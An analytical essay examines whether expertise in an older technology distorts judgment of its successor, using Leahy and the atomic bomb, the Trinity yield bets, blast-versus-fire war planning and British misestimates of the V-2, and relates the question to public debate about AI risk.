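# When expertise in an older technology misleads judgments about its successor

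## What the claim is and what would test it

In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to President Harry Truman, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had specialized in gunnery and had once headed the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. In his memoir *I Was There* (1950), he blamed the mistake on his long experience with naval explosives. Kennesaw State University's *Testimony of Akira Onogi*, a set of readings on Hiroshima, reprints part of the memoir.

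Leahy's explanation is an instance of the more general claim that knowing an established technology well can mislead a person about the technology that replaces it. The claim matters now because many people who speak publicly about what AI can do, and how dangerous it is, made their names in a neighbouring field or in an older kind of AI. If the claim is true, listeners should discount some of what these people say. If it is false, or true only under narrow conditions, the objection that they only know the old technology is mostly an excuse for ignoring knowledgeable people.

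The claim is that expertise in a predecessor technology can make an expert's judgment about its successor worse than their general ability would suggest. A predecessor technology is the established technology or method in which the expert trained. A successor technology does the same job by a different principle. For example, an atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting nuclei, while a naval shell gets it from a chemical reaction.

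The claim compares Leahy with a hypothetical person who was as able and careful as he was and had the same briefings, but had never worked with naval guns. The nearest real substitute is an informed outsider, someone of similar general ability who has the same information about the newer technology but no career in the older one.

In the strong version of the claim, experts in the older technology judge its successor less accurately than informed outsiders do. Where that is true, a listener should ask an outsider instead. In the weak version, experts are no more accurate than outsiders but are more confident. If only the weak version is true, an expert's opinion is worth as much as any other informed opinion, and the danger is that listeners will give it extra weight because of the expert's title and tone.

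Psychologists have proposed mechanisms for both versions of the claim. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, describes "cognitive entrenchment", in which the mental schemas a person uses to think about a field are highly stable. An entrenched expert would keep applying the old schema where it no longer fits, which could produce the strong version. Dane also argues that entrenchment depends on the expert's working environment and focus of attention, so experts can avoid it. The weak version may not require entrenchment. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, propose that social norms entitle experts to be somewhat dogmatic, and that people who feel expert act on that entitlement. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which a general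 trivia quiz left some participants feeling like experts. That feeling made them less willing to switch investment funds when one did badly, even though they had no old knowledge of investing to mislead them.

### Shared constraints and carried-over assumptions

Most of what an expert knows about an old technology is true, and some of it stays true of the new one. For example, someone who has driven petrol cars for thirty years knows that air resistance increases with speed, and that a car burns more fuel per kilometre in town than on the highway. According to The Conversation, a Toyota Corolla with a 1.8-litre engine uses 7.9 litres per 100 kilometres in the city and 6.2 on the highway.

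Now the driver buys an electric car. The first piece of knowledge still holds, because any car has to push air out of the way, but the second is reversed. A petrol car in town wastes fuel while idling and loses energy as heat each time it brakes. An electric motor stops when the car stops, and the car recovers much of its braking energy by running the motor as a generator. According to *Where the Energy Goes*, a page that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs for the US government, an electric car's efficiency can exceed 94% in the city and 77% on the highway, counting the energy recovered in braking. Canada's official fuel guide for 2022, cited by The Conversation, also shows that electric cars on average use less energy in the city than on the highway.

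Air resistance is a shared constraint, a limit that applies to both the old technology and the new one. The belief about town driving is a carried-over assumption, a premise that is true of the old technology and that a person applies to the new one, often without stating it. The two feel the same to the driver because thirty years of fuel bills have confirmed both. But a belief that is true because of air resistance remains true when the engine changes, while one that is true because of how the old engine works may not.

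Carried-over assumptions can also make people too optimistic. A petrol engine warms the cabin with waste heat, so its driver learns to assume that heating uses almost no extra fuel. An electric car has to heat the cabin from its battery, and in very cold city driving, heating and other accessories can take more than 40% of the energy, according to *Where the Energy Goes*. An experienced petrol driver will therefore expect too much of an electric car in cold weather.

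### Other explanations of the same error

An expert may be wrong about a successor technology for reasons unrelated to assumptions carried over from the older one. At least three such reasons could explain a case like Leahy's.

One rival explanation is vested interest. Several American commanders played down the atomic bomb after the war, saying that blockade or conventional bombing had already beaten Japan, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Bombings* interprets such remarks partly as manoeuvring over budgets. These commanders were disputing whether the bomb had been necessary, whereas Leahy was wrong about whether it would work. If vested interest explains experts' errors, those errors should lean toward whatever benefits their profession. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked for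 this among specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons, who have a career reason to exaggerate the danger. Forecasters in general overestimated the risk, but the specialists did so less than the non-specialists, contrary to what self-interest would lead us to expect.

Age is harder to rule out because people gain experience as they get older. *As Leahy Saw It*, Neumann's review of the memoir, presents the admiral as a member of the Annapolis class of 1897 with old-fashioned ideas about war, and does not mention ordnance. William Parsons, a naval ordnance expert a generation younger, worked on the bomb and armed it aboard the plane that dropped it on Hiroshima. But Parsons also had inside knowledge of the project, so comparing the two men cannot show whether age, information or something else made the difference. Separating age from expertise requires studying young specialists in the old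 technology and old people from outside the field.

Forecasting whether the bomb would work was also difficult in itself. The U.S. Army's official history says that at the end of 1944 nobody could guarantee it would work, and that secrecy kept the whole subject out of strategic planning. A Washington Times review (2007) of a book by the historian Michael Gordin reports that Truman's top advisers feared the first two bombs would not explode as planned, and that they could not agree on whether the bomb was a new kind of weapon or a much larger conventional explosive. Unlike Leahy, most of these people had never run the Bureau of Ordnance. Leahy was more emphatic than they were, which fits the weak version of the claim at least as well as the strong one.

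Large forecasting errors are also common enough that experts will make some by chance. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Sometimes nearly everyone is wrong together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. When specialists and able generalists make the same mistake, it is poor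 evidence that specialization caused it.

### Four kinds of judgment

"Was the expert right about the new technology?" is usually several questions, and Leahy's answers to them were of very uneven quality.

- Feasibility: can the thing work at all? Leahy said no, and the first test proved him wrong.
- Size or timing: how large will the effect be, and how soon will it come? Neumann notes that Leahy went on doubting the bomb's killing power even after the announcement of the Hiroshima explosion. That is a separate error, since by then he knew that the bomb worked.
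- Consequences: what will people do with it? Leahy wrote in the memoir that potential enemies would have the bomb, which was sound but no great feat, because the Soviet Union had tested one in 1949, before the book appeared. According to *A-Bombing of Japan Was Needless*, a newspaper report of March 1950, he also thought it a practical certainty that enemies would some day attack the United States with atomic bombs. More than seventy-five years later none has.
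- Defence: what protects against it? The same report gives his answer, that without an iron-clad guarantee the country needed more and better atomic bombs than any potential enemy. Navies had long reasoned about battleships in much the same way.

There is some reason to expect old expertise to mislead most about feasibility, because whether a device can work depends on its operating principle, which has changed. What governments do with a weapon depends on the governments, and half a century of military service might teach an expert something about them. This is a guess, though, and Leahy's certainty about a future attack shows that an expert can also misjudge consequences, in his case by being too alarmed. But the difference between the questions does mean that an expert who blunders on one of the four should not automatically be dismissed on the other three.

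The kind of judgment also affects whether the expert is judging outside their expertise. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when someone passes judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. Leahy had little reason to think he was doing this, because everyone called the weapon a bomb, and bombs were his field. He recognized afterwards that "'Bomb' is the wrong word to use for this new weapon."

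### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the claim has three requirements. Somebody must have recorded the judgment before the outcome was known, because people misremember their old opinions to fit what happened. A comparison group must have answered the same question. And whoever assembled the cases must not have picked them for how they turned out. Leahy's story meets none of these requirements. His prediction comes to us from Truman's memoirs and his own, both published years after Hiroshima, no matched outsider answered the same question, and people retell the story because he was wrong.

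The study by Tetlock and colleagues meets the requirements, though its subject is world politics. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, after a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The researchers chose the candidates based on what was known at the time, such as an active or abandoned weapons programme, and scored the answers in 2022. They counted forecasters as specialists if the topic was central to their professional work, and compared them with the other forecasters.

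The measure was the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. On nuclear proliferation, the specialists were clearly more accurate, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 for the others. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

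A total score of this kind cannot distinguish the strong version of the claim from the weak one. Suppose two people are each right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions. One attaches a probability of 60% to every answer and averages 0.24. The other attaches 90% and averages 0.33. They know the same amount, so the difference of 0.09 comes entirely from overconfidence. A test therefore has to measure separately how often people are right and how well their stated confidence matches that record. Tetlock and colleagues did split the scores, and the border specialists matched the non-specialists almost exactly on both parts. Their expertise added nothing, but it did not make them less accurate or more overconfident, so neither version of the claim fits them.

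The samples were small, with 15 proliferation specialists among 47 forecasters and 9 border specialists among 34. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, so a single event could have changed the result. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as having one. UCLA Anderson Review describes studies in which social scientists did no better than laypeople at forecasting how the pandemic would change society. Without the laypeople's forecasts, it would be unclear whether the scientists lacked a skill that others had or the questions were hard. But laypeople can also be too easy a standard. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts in the 2022 tournament did far better than educated members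 of the public, about as well as superforecasters, and no better than a rule that extended the current trend. A test of the claim about old technology should compare experts with able people who know as much about the successor as the experts do.

Little evidence will meet every requirement. A case history like Leahy's can show how a mistake happened, sometimes in the expert's own words, but not how common such mistakes are. Its explanation of the mistake may also be wrong. Leahy could say what he had believed in 1945, but he could not know what he would have believed if he had not served in the Navy. Experiments can test causes because the researcher controls the problem. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, studies whether experts miss the best solution when a familiar but poorer one is available, an effect known as mental set or *Einstellung*. However, a laboratory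 puzzle has a known answer and takes minutes, while a judgment about a new technology may take decades to check.

Archives of whole sciences and industries can show how often experts in an older technology misjudge its successor, which case histories cannot, provided that the historian also counts the times the experts were right. But when an established firm passes up a new technology, the records may not show whether its engineers misjudged the technology or its managers were protecting existing sales. Scored forecasts come closest to a fair test, but only on questions that resolve in time to be scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, accuracy on short-run questions had no significant correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so we cannot yet use forecasters' accuracy on next year's benchmarks to decide whom to believe about the end of the century.

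A survey can show that people with one background are more worried about AI than people with another, but not which group is right. Even if it classifies people correctly, their backgrounds may explain little about why they disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both helped to build modern machine learning, so a survey would put them in the same group. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that Hinton's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%, and lists LeCun among the scientists who take the opposite view.

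## Explosives experts and the atomic bomb

The best-known version of Leahy's prediction comes from Truman's memoir *Year of Decisions* (1955). Truman writes that Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, was explaining the atomic bomb at the White House when Leahy called it the biggest fool thing the country had ever done. Leahy said the bomb would never go off, adding, "I speak as an expert in explosives."

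Leahy himself gives a slightly different explanation in the part of *I Was There* that Kennesaw State University reprints. He admits to "discounting the effectiveness of the atomic bomb", which sounds more like underestimating the damage it would do than doubting that it would work. He blames his years with explosives but names no belief that was true of naval shells and false of the bomb, so it is hard to say which assumption, if any, he carried over.

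Leahy had first treated the bomb as an ordinary explosive, but his revised opinion was also questionable. His memoir describes the bomb as a poisonous thing that kills by radioactivity more than by explosive force. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, quotes contrary testimony that the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima and Nagasaki, gave to a Senate committee in December 1945. Morrison said that within a thousand yards of the explosion, blast or burns killed all but about one person in every house or two, and radiation then killed those survivors.

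### Kistiakowsky and the explosive lenses

George Kistiakowsky had a better claim to expertise in explosives. A physical chemist, he ran wartime research on conventional explosives for the National Defense Research Committee, then led the Explosives Division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Kistiakowsky's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he told the writer Richard Rhodes how he came to the subject.

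Around 1941 a committee advising President Roosevelt asked the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky what an atomic explosion equal to several thousand tons of TNT would do. Nobody had seen one, so he had a young colleague collect records of large accidental explosions, such as the one that wrecked Halifax in 1917 and another at a German fertilizer works a few years later. They plotted the damaged area against the estimated size of each explosion, and Kistiakowsky extended the curve to larger explosions. His chapter for the committee's report covered only blast. He said he had not considered heat radiation, and he did not ask himself about ionizing radiation or fallout.

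Kistiakowsky's problem at Los Alamos was implosion. A sphere of plutonium too small to explode on its own will explode if it is squeezed hard and evenly enough, because neutrons from one splitting nucleus then travel a shorter distance before they hit another. A surrounding shell of ordinary high explosive had to provide the squeeze. But an explosion spreads outward from its detonator, and several spreading waves would strike the sphere unevenly. His division therefore built the shell out of explosive lenses, each combining a fast explosive with a slow one. The wave bends where it passes from one to the other, much as light bends on entering glass, so a spreading wave begins to converge on the centre. About a hundred cast pieces had to fit together to within a few thousandths of an inch in a sphere five feet across.

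Most of the physicists doubted that the explosive lenses would work. The Trinity test, the first trial of an atomic bomb, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Thirty-eight hours earlier, a trial of the lenses had suggested that the physicists were right. Kistiakowsky remembered "enormous emotional outbursts", but the lenses worked in the Trinity test.

Kistiakowsky's confidence in them came from the older technology, high explosives, which he regarded as exact mechanisms that a designer could control. He had already quarrelled with Army ordnance over how explosives behave. The Army insisted on bronze tools instead of steel, but his researchers concluded that accidents came from friction heat in a confined space, which made a blunt bronze drill more dangerous than a sharp steel one. By his account, they worked more than half a million days during the war without a major accident caused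 by explosives.

Leahy and Kistiakowsky therefore had different kinds of expertise in explosives. Leahy had worked with them as a user and administrator, while Kistiakowsky had studied why they behave as they do, which is more useful for judging what existing knowledge will still apply to an unfamiliar design. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Kistiakowsky, like Parsons, worked inside the project.

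 Inside information did not save him from a large error of his own.

### The Trinity betting pool

Scientists at Los Alamos ran a betting pool on the bomb's yield, the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory's wartime years, reports that most guesses were low, and that as late as 10 July the project considered 4,000 tons the most probable yield. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, wrote in *Notes on the "Trinity" Test* (Conant, 1945) that entries ran from zero to 18,000 tons, with perhaps one at 50,000. Conant favoured 4,400 tons but never entered the pool.

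| Who | Guess (tons of TNT) | Yield divided by guess |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer, physicist and laboratory director (reputedly) | 200 | 100 |
| Kistiakowsky, explosives chemist | about 1,000 | 20 |
| Project's most probable figure, 10 July | 4,000 | 5 |
| Conant, chemist (did not enter) | 4,400 | 4.5 |
| Isidor Rabi, physicist | 18,000 | 1.1 |
| Edward Teller, physicist | about 45,000 | 0.4 |

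The last column assumes a yield of 20,000 tons, the figure in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Trinity*. Estimates on the day were lower. Oppenheimer first announced 2,100 tons, then 7,000 after correcting a conversion error, and by noon the best estimate was between 10,000 and 15,000. In 2021 Hugh Selby and colleagues at Los Alamos revised the yield to about 24,800 tons, which makes most of the guesses slightly less accurate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, reported success "beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone" in a document reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Almost no one except Teller had expected a higher yield.

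The pool gives no evidence that knowing about explosives made a person's guess worse. The explosives expert guessed twenty times too low, but the physicist in charge reputedly guessed a hundred times too low. Rabi won, but *Los Alamos* says he chose 18,000 only because others had taken all the low numbers, and the laboratory's later account says he bought the last number left. Physicists had also doubted atomic energy, which Ernest Rutherford dismissed in 1933.

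Bets are an imperfect record of belief. According to *Los Alamos*, Oppenheimer bet $10 against Kistiakowsky's salary that the bomb would not work at all. Kistiakowsky remembered betting six or seven hundred dollars against ten that the explosive part would work and produce some nuclear reaction. In both accounts, Oppenheimer bet against the bomb, but he may have wanted only a small consolation if two years of work failed.

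When Rhodes asked whether low estimates of the yield reflected doubts about the explosives, Kistiakowsky said yes. He also had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield. The museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* calls the two groups' positions exact opposites. That overstates the contrast, given how many physicists guessed low, but each group does seem to have trusted its own half of the bomb and doubted the other.

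By his own account, Kistiakowsky was judging other people's nuclear physics when he made his bet, which is epistemic trespassing. His chart of industrial accidents might seem to explain the bet, since the largest were equal to only a few thousand tons of TNT, but he did not say it did. The physicists who dismissed his lenses were also trespassing, because explosives were his field and not theirs.

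### "Just another bomb"

Some experts on conventional bombing continued to play down the atomic bomb after seeing its effects. Alexander de Seversky, an aviator who had written a popular book on air power, surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and spoke to American reporters in Tokyo. Time summarized his message as "the atomic bomb is just another bomb." He blamed much of the damage on flimsy Japanese construction and said that in an American city of steel and concrete, one of these bombs would have done no more damage than a ten-ton TNT bomb.

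Knowledge of ordinary explosives was enough to show that this was wrong. A blast wave weakens as its energy spreads through more air, and the volume of air within a distance R grows with R³. To produce the same pressure twice as far away, a bomb needs about eight times the energy. For a bomb of yield W, the distance at which blast does a given amount of damage therefore follows the rule

R (blast) ∝ W^(1/3)

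The rule applies to both TNT and uranium because both explosions push on the same air. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons, 1,500 times that of de Seversky's ten-ton bomb. Its blast should have reached about 11 times as far and wrecked about 130 times the area. For his comparison to hold, American buildings would have had to make up that whole difference.

Morrison testified that an American city "would be as badly damaged as a Japanese city". Brodie thought this was an exaggeration in the opposite direction. He argued that strong buildings would help near the edge of the damaged area but not within a mile of the explosion, and that most American cities had square miles of wooden houses anyway.

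Some officers of the Army Air Forces made the better argument that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Bernard Brodie, a scholar of strategy, answered them in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). He conceded their point about damage, which the cube-root rule explains. One huge bomb wastes much of its energy by hitting the centre of its target far harder than is needed to destroy it. By the rule, a single 20,000-ton bomb wrecks about as much ground as 740 one-ton bombs if their circles of damage do not overlap.

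The officers understood the damage an atomic bomb could do well enough, but they missed what it meant for an air force. Brodie wrote that destroying Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken at least 500 bomber sorties, and that the same 500 bombers carrying atomic bombs could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time.

Brodie found a similar mistake about defence. On 28 August 1944, the best day of the campaign against German V-1 flying bombs, the British shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and only four reached London. Brodie remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought the record good. Air defence had always worked by reducing an attack to what the target could absorb. A target could not absorb even a few atomic bombs, so an officer who expected defences to catch up, as they had with earlier weapons, was carrying over an old assumption.

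Brodie accepted that military officers knew their own business, but he thought their predictions rested on military history, in which most of them were not expert. He also had a stake in the old technology, having written *A Guide to Naval Strategy*, whose third edition appeared in 1944. His naval expertise evidently did not stop him from arguing two years later that American sea power might have become largely redundant at the moment of its greatest strength. He used the phrase "pre-atomic thinking" for plans to keep a small peacetime force and expand it after war broke out, which assumed that the factories would still be there.

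### Why blast was only part of the answer

The quarrel over de Seversky's claim was about blast, and so was Kistiakowsky's chart. But an atomic bomb also gives off roughly a third of its energy as light and heat, a far larger share than a chemical explosive does. In clear air this energy travels in straight lines and spreads over the surface of a sphere, and that surface grows with R². The distance at which heat can set a given material alight therefore follows a different rule:

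R (heat) ∝ W^(1/2)

Haze shortens the distance, and so does the slower pulse of heat from a very large bomb, so the square root is only approximate.

If the yield rises by a factor of 20, the ratio between the usual figure for Trinity and Kistiakowsky's bet, the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.7 (the cube root of 20) and the heat radius by a factor of 4.5. Blast then covers about 7 times as much ground, and heat covers 20 times as much. Someone who measures only blast will therefore underestimate the effects of a large weapon by more than those of a small one.

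Leaving heat radiation out had been reasonable for TNT, and nothing on Kistiakowsky's chart was false. The blast curve carried over to the atomic bomb, and so did the habit of treating blast as the whole of the damage. That habit is harder to notice than a false belief because nobody has to state it.

### Fire in American war plans

In *Whole World on Fire*, her 2004 book on nuclear planning, Stanford University researcher Lynn Eden found that American war plans counted blast damage but ignored fire damage for more than half a century. She summarized the argument in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005). A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area at once. The fires merge, the hot air above them rises, and air rushes in from the edges at hurricane force, making them burn harder. At Hiroshima, such a mass fire burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.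 Eden argues that for weapons of about 100 kilotons or more, fire would usually do severe damage two to five times farther out than blast.

Eden traces the omission to bombing practice before and during the Second World War. Air force intelligence wanted to know how to destroy particular installations with high explosives. That emphasis shaped the official survey of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose investigators saw fire as interfering with their measurements of blast. The engineers who then built the military's damage-prediction system were experts on how structures respond to pressure. Their predictions of blast damage improved as they worked on them, but few people worked on fire, and it came to seem inherently unpredictable.

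Kistiakowsky, who had himself neglected heat and fire in 1941, was one of the people who noticed that the planners were doing the same. As President Eisenhower's science adviser, he wrote that they "used blast effect as the only criterion of damage" and so might be asking for more weapons than they needed.

His criticism changed little. From the late 1970s the physicist Harold Brode led a small team that worked out how to predict fire damage for use in targeting. Early in 1991 the government came close to adopting the method, but it had shelved the project by the end of the year. In 2002, when American officials wanted to warn India and Pakistan about the consequences of a nuclear war, an intelligence assessment put the deaths at twelve million without counting any from mass fire. As of October 2004 the war plan still did not account for fire damage.

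Peter Zimmerman (2005), a physicist at King's College London, reviewed *Whole World on Fire* in *Physics Today* and accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only secrecy, pressure and inertia. He said weapons experts had long known that blast dominates at tens of kilotons and fire at much larger yields, which Hans Bethe had explained in *Scientific American* in 1950. Reliable calculations of mass fire did not exist until the 1980s. He also said Eden exaggerated the role of fire by imagining a bomb that exploded at ground level, where it does less blast damage than in the air.

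Letters followed in July under the heading *Book Review on Fire* (2005). Eden pointed out that her example was a 300-kiloton bomb 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, not a 100-kiloton bomb on the ground, and that the book argues against a conspiracy. Zimmerman apologized for the errors, which he blamed on picking up the wrong printout, but stood by his objection. He said that, by the cube-root rule, a fair comparison with Hiroshima needed a burst at about 5,000 feet. Brode defended the lower height, arguing that a planner who wanted to destroy the Pentagon, with its underground levels, might well choose it.

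Zimmerman's arithmetic is right, but it also supports Eden's argument. A 300-kiloton bomb has 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so the same factors apply, 2.7 for the reach of blast and 4.5 for the reach of fire. If blast and fire reached about equally far at Hiroshima, fire from the larger bomb would reach about 1.7 times as far as blast. That is less than Eden's figure of two to five times, but the ratio depends on the target, because a concrete building survives pressures that flatten a wooden house. Zimmerman also regards the largest weapons as chiefly incendiary. On that view, planners who counted only blast left out the main effect of those weapons.

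It is less clear why they did so. Brode recalled that structural engineers had helped design the targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire had taken part. John Lewis, who had planned nuclear tests for the Defense Department, described a kind of "group-think". Test engineers kept experiments on ignition separate from those on buildings, and as results from bare test structures replaced the Japanese evidence, the fire damage was overlooked. Zimmerman pointed to a simpler reason in Eden's own book, where Vice Admiral Michael Colley says that planners did not need fire because the attack was already devastating. An officer who thinks that way may understand fire well but see no use for an estimate of the damage it would cause.

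Eden replied that when an organization's professionals concentrate on some problems, they may become worse at noticing and solving others. This describes organizations better than individuals. Bethe and Kistiakowsky both knew about heat, and Brode, who did the most to include fire in the calculations, had spent the first decades of his career on blast.

The science is also still in dispute. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) acknowledges that other researchers, who modelled fire on a smaller scale, held that nobody could predict firestorms reliably. She sided with Brode and the physicist Theodore Postol because their reasoning was consistent with the historical fires, but she accepts that they may be wrong. If they are right, a blast specialist judged nuclear fire better than many professional fire researchers did.

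## Solid-fuel rocket specialists and the V-2

In April 1943 the British Army asked its rocket specialists whether Germany could build a rocket that would reach England. Agents had been reporting trials on the Baltic coast since December. Unlike Leahy, the specialists wrote down their answer long before anyone could check it.

Alwyn Crow, who ran rocket development for the Ministry of Supply, was one of the specialists involved in a paper that reached the Chiefs of Staff on 11 April. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, the paper described a missile 95 feet long, weighing nine and a half tons, and launched from a projector (a launching frame) about a hundred yards long. The historian thinks these figures assumed a solid fuel, though the paper did not state this.

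The paper did state another assumption, that the Germans would need the long projector unless they had found a very accurate way to steer a rocket in flight. They had found one, using gyroscopes that moved vanes in the exhaust. A reader of the paper would have known to look for evidence about steering, but had no similar prompt to ask about fuel. It therefore helps to ask experts what their estimates take for granted.

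Crow's experience was with cordite, a solid propellant also used in guns. In a 1947 lecture, *The Rocket as a Weapon of War in the British Forces*, he said his team had chosen it over liquid fuel to keep the design simple. That was sensible for anti-aircraft rockets, which factories had to make in huge numbers. But the cordite burned at about 2,500°C inside the steel tube that held it, and the tubes the team could get were heavier than it wanted. Crow did not think long-range rockets were absurd. In 1936 his group had considered designs with ranges of 500 and 900 miles, roughly the distances from London to Berlin and Rome, before anti-aircraft work took priority.

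### The estimates of 1943

The April paper's weight estimate was close, but later estimates were much worse. Duncan Sandys, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, took over the investigation that month, and in May he tentatively suggested that the rocket weighed seventy tons. In June, aerial photographs of Peenemünde, the German research station on the Baltic, showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet across.

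R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, described in *The Scientific Intelligencer* (1956) how the experts estimated the rocket's weight from its size. The only practicable rockets they knew burned cordite in a steel case that weighed as much as the charge. Their reasoning was sound if the fuel was cordite. Steel and cordite are both dense, so a rocket as big as the one in the photographs would weigh about 80 tons. Nobody would build such a heavy case to deliver a small bomb, so the warhead had to weigh about ten tons.

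Jones's later accounts attribute the 80-ton figure to the experts. But his own section, Air Scientific Intelligence, had accepted a similar weight in *Miracle Weapons*, an interim report dated 26 June 1943.

| Date | Estimate | Length (feet) | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | Army paper | 95 | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| May 1943 | Sandys, first report | 20 | 70 | up to 10 |
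| 26 June 1943 | Air Scientific Intelligence | 38 | 40–80 | — |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys, third report | about 38 | 60–100 | 2–8 (explosive only) |
| August 1944 | Jones | — | 12 | 1 |
| | Actual V-2 | 46 | nearly 13 | just under 1 |

The actual V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. It stood upright on a simple platform of concrete or rough wooden sleepers, and it was light enough to move by road before it was fuelled.

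The mistake had practical consequences. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that a ten-ton warhead might kill six hundred people, and by early autumn the government had plans to move 100,000 Londoners to safer areas. Meanwhile, intelligence officers searched the French coast for large projectors that did not exist.

### Why the casing matters

A rocket gains speed by throwing gas backwards. How much speed it gains depends on how fast the gas leaves and how much of the rocket's weight is fuel:

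Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass when full, m₁ is its mass when the fuel is gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance.

The V-2 weighed about 13 tons full and 4 tons after burning its 9 tons of alcohol and oxygen, giving a mass ratio of 13 / 4 = 3.25. W. G. A. Perring of the Royal Aircraft Establishment gave the exhaust speed as about 7,000 feet per second in *The Mechanism of the German Rocket Bomb ("V2")* (Perring, 1945). Multiplying the exhaust speed by the natural logarithm of the mass ratio, 1.18, gives a theoretical top speed of about 8,250 feet per second. Gravity and air resistance reduced the actual top speed to about 5,000 feet per second.

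Suppose the rocket has the same exhaust speed but a casing as heavy as its fuel, as in the cordite rockets Jones described. If we ignore the warhead, the mass ratio is 2. Since ln 2 is 0.69, the rocket gains only 59% as much speed as before. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, because a faster missile stays up longer and covers more ground each second. The square of 0.59 is 0.35, so the range falls to about a third. A rocket that could have flown 200 miles would fly about 70, which is too short to reach London from Calais. A bigger rocket with the same mass ratio would go no faster, because the equation depends on the ratio of the masses and not on their size.

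A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel in the same casing that stores it, so the whole casing has to be heavy enough to withstand the pressure of the hot gas. For a cylinder of a given material, the weight of wall needed is proportional to the pressure multiplied by the volume inside. In the V-2, only the combustion chamber, about three feet across, and the parts feeding it had to withstand some 20 atmospheres. The two fuel tanks, which held about 300 cubic feet in total, were at little more than normal air pressure, so the Germans could make them from thin light alloy. Perring calculated that structure made up 13% of the V-2's weight, compared with 29% for a high-speed bomber.

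The tanks could be light because a pump, driven by a steam turbine of 500 to 600 horsepower, forced the fuel from them into the high-pressure combustion chamber. When Perring presented his findings to engineers in October 1945, someone asked why the Germans had not pressurized the tanks instead. The answer was that tanks able to hold 20 atmospheres would have been far too heavy. A liquid-fuel rocket without a pump therefore has much the same weight problem as a cordite rocket.

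The rocket equation applies to both solid-fuel and liquid-fuel rockets, and Crow understood it. His lecture explains that a fast rocket needs a high ratio of propellant to total weight. But he carried over from solid-fuel rockets the assumption that the casing had to be heavy.

### Lord Cherwell's hoax

The most prominent sceptic, Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), was a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser, not a rocket specialist. At a meeting of the Defence Committee on 29 June 1943, he argued that the Germans were unlikely to spend their effort on such an unwieldy weapon. He also thought it suspicious that they had left the objects at Peenemünde uncovered and without camouflage. The story looked to him like a hoax to hide something real, possibly a flying bomb.

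Sandys replied that Peenemünde was plainly a valuable station, and that a hoax likely to get it bombed would be absurd. Jones, who agreed, had evidence from a circular about petrol coupons that a clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent out (Jones, 1947, *Scientific Intelligence*). The addresses were apparently listed in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above stations that the British already knew to be important. The committee decided to attack, and Bomber Command sent 597 aircraft on the night of 17 August.

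Cherwell argued that the rocket, if it existed, weighed sixty tons or more, and that the Germans would not build one that size, so there was no rocket. He was right that they would not build a sixty-ton rocket, but wrong to conclude that there was none. In October he still expected the rocket to turn out to be "a mare's nest", and according to the official history his objections still assumed a weight of about sixty tons. The assumption that the rocket used cordite had therefore made some people too alarmed and Cherwell too dismissive.

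Walker (1967), reviewing David Irving's *The Mare's Nest* for a CIA journal, blames Cherwell's scepticism on personal jealousy of Sandys. Jealousy may have contributed, but anyone who accepted the experts' estimate of the rocket's weight had a reason to doubt the rocket.

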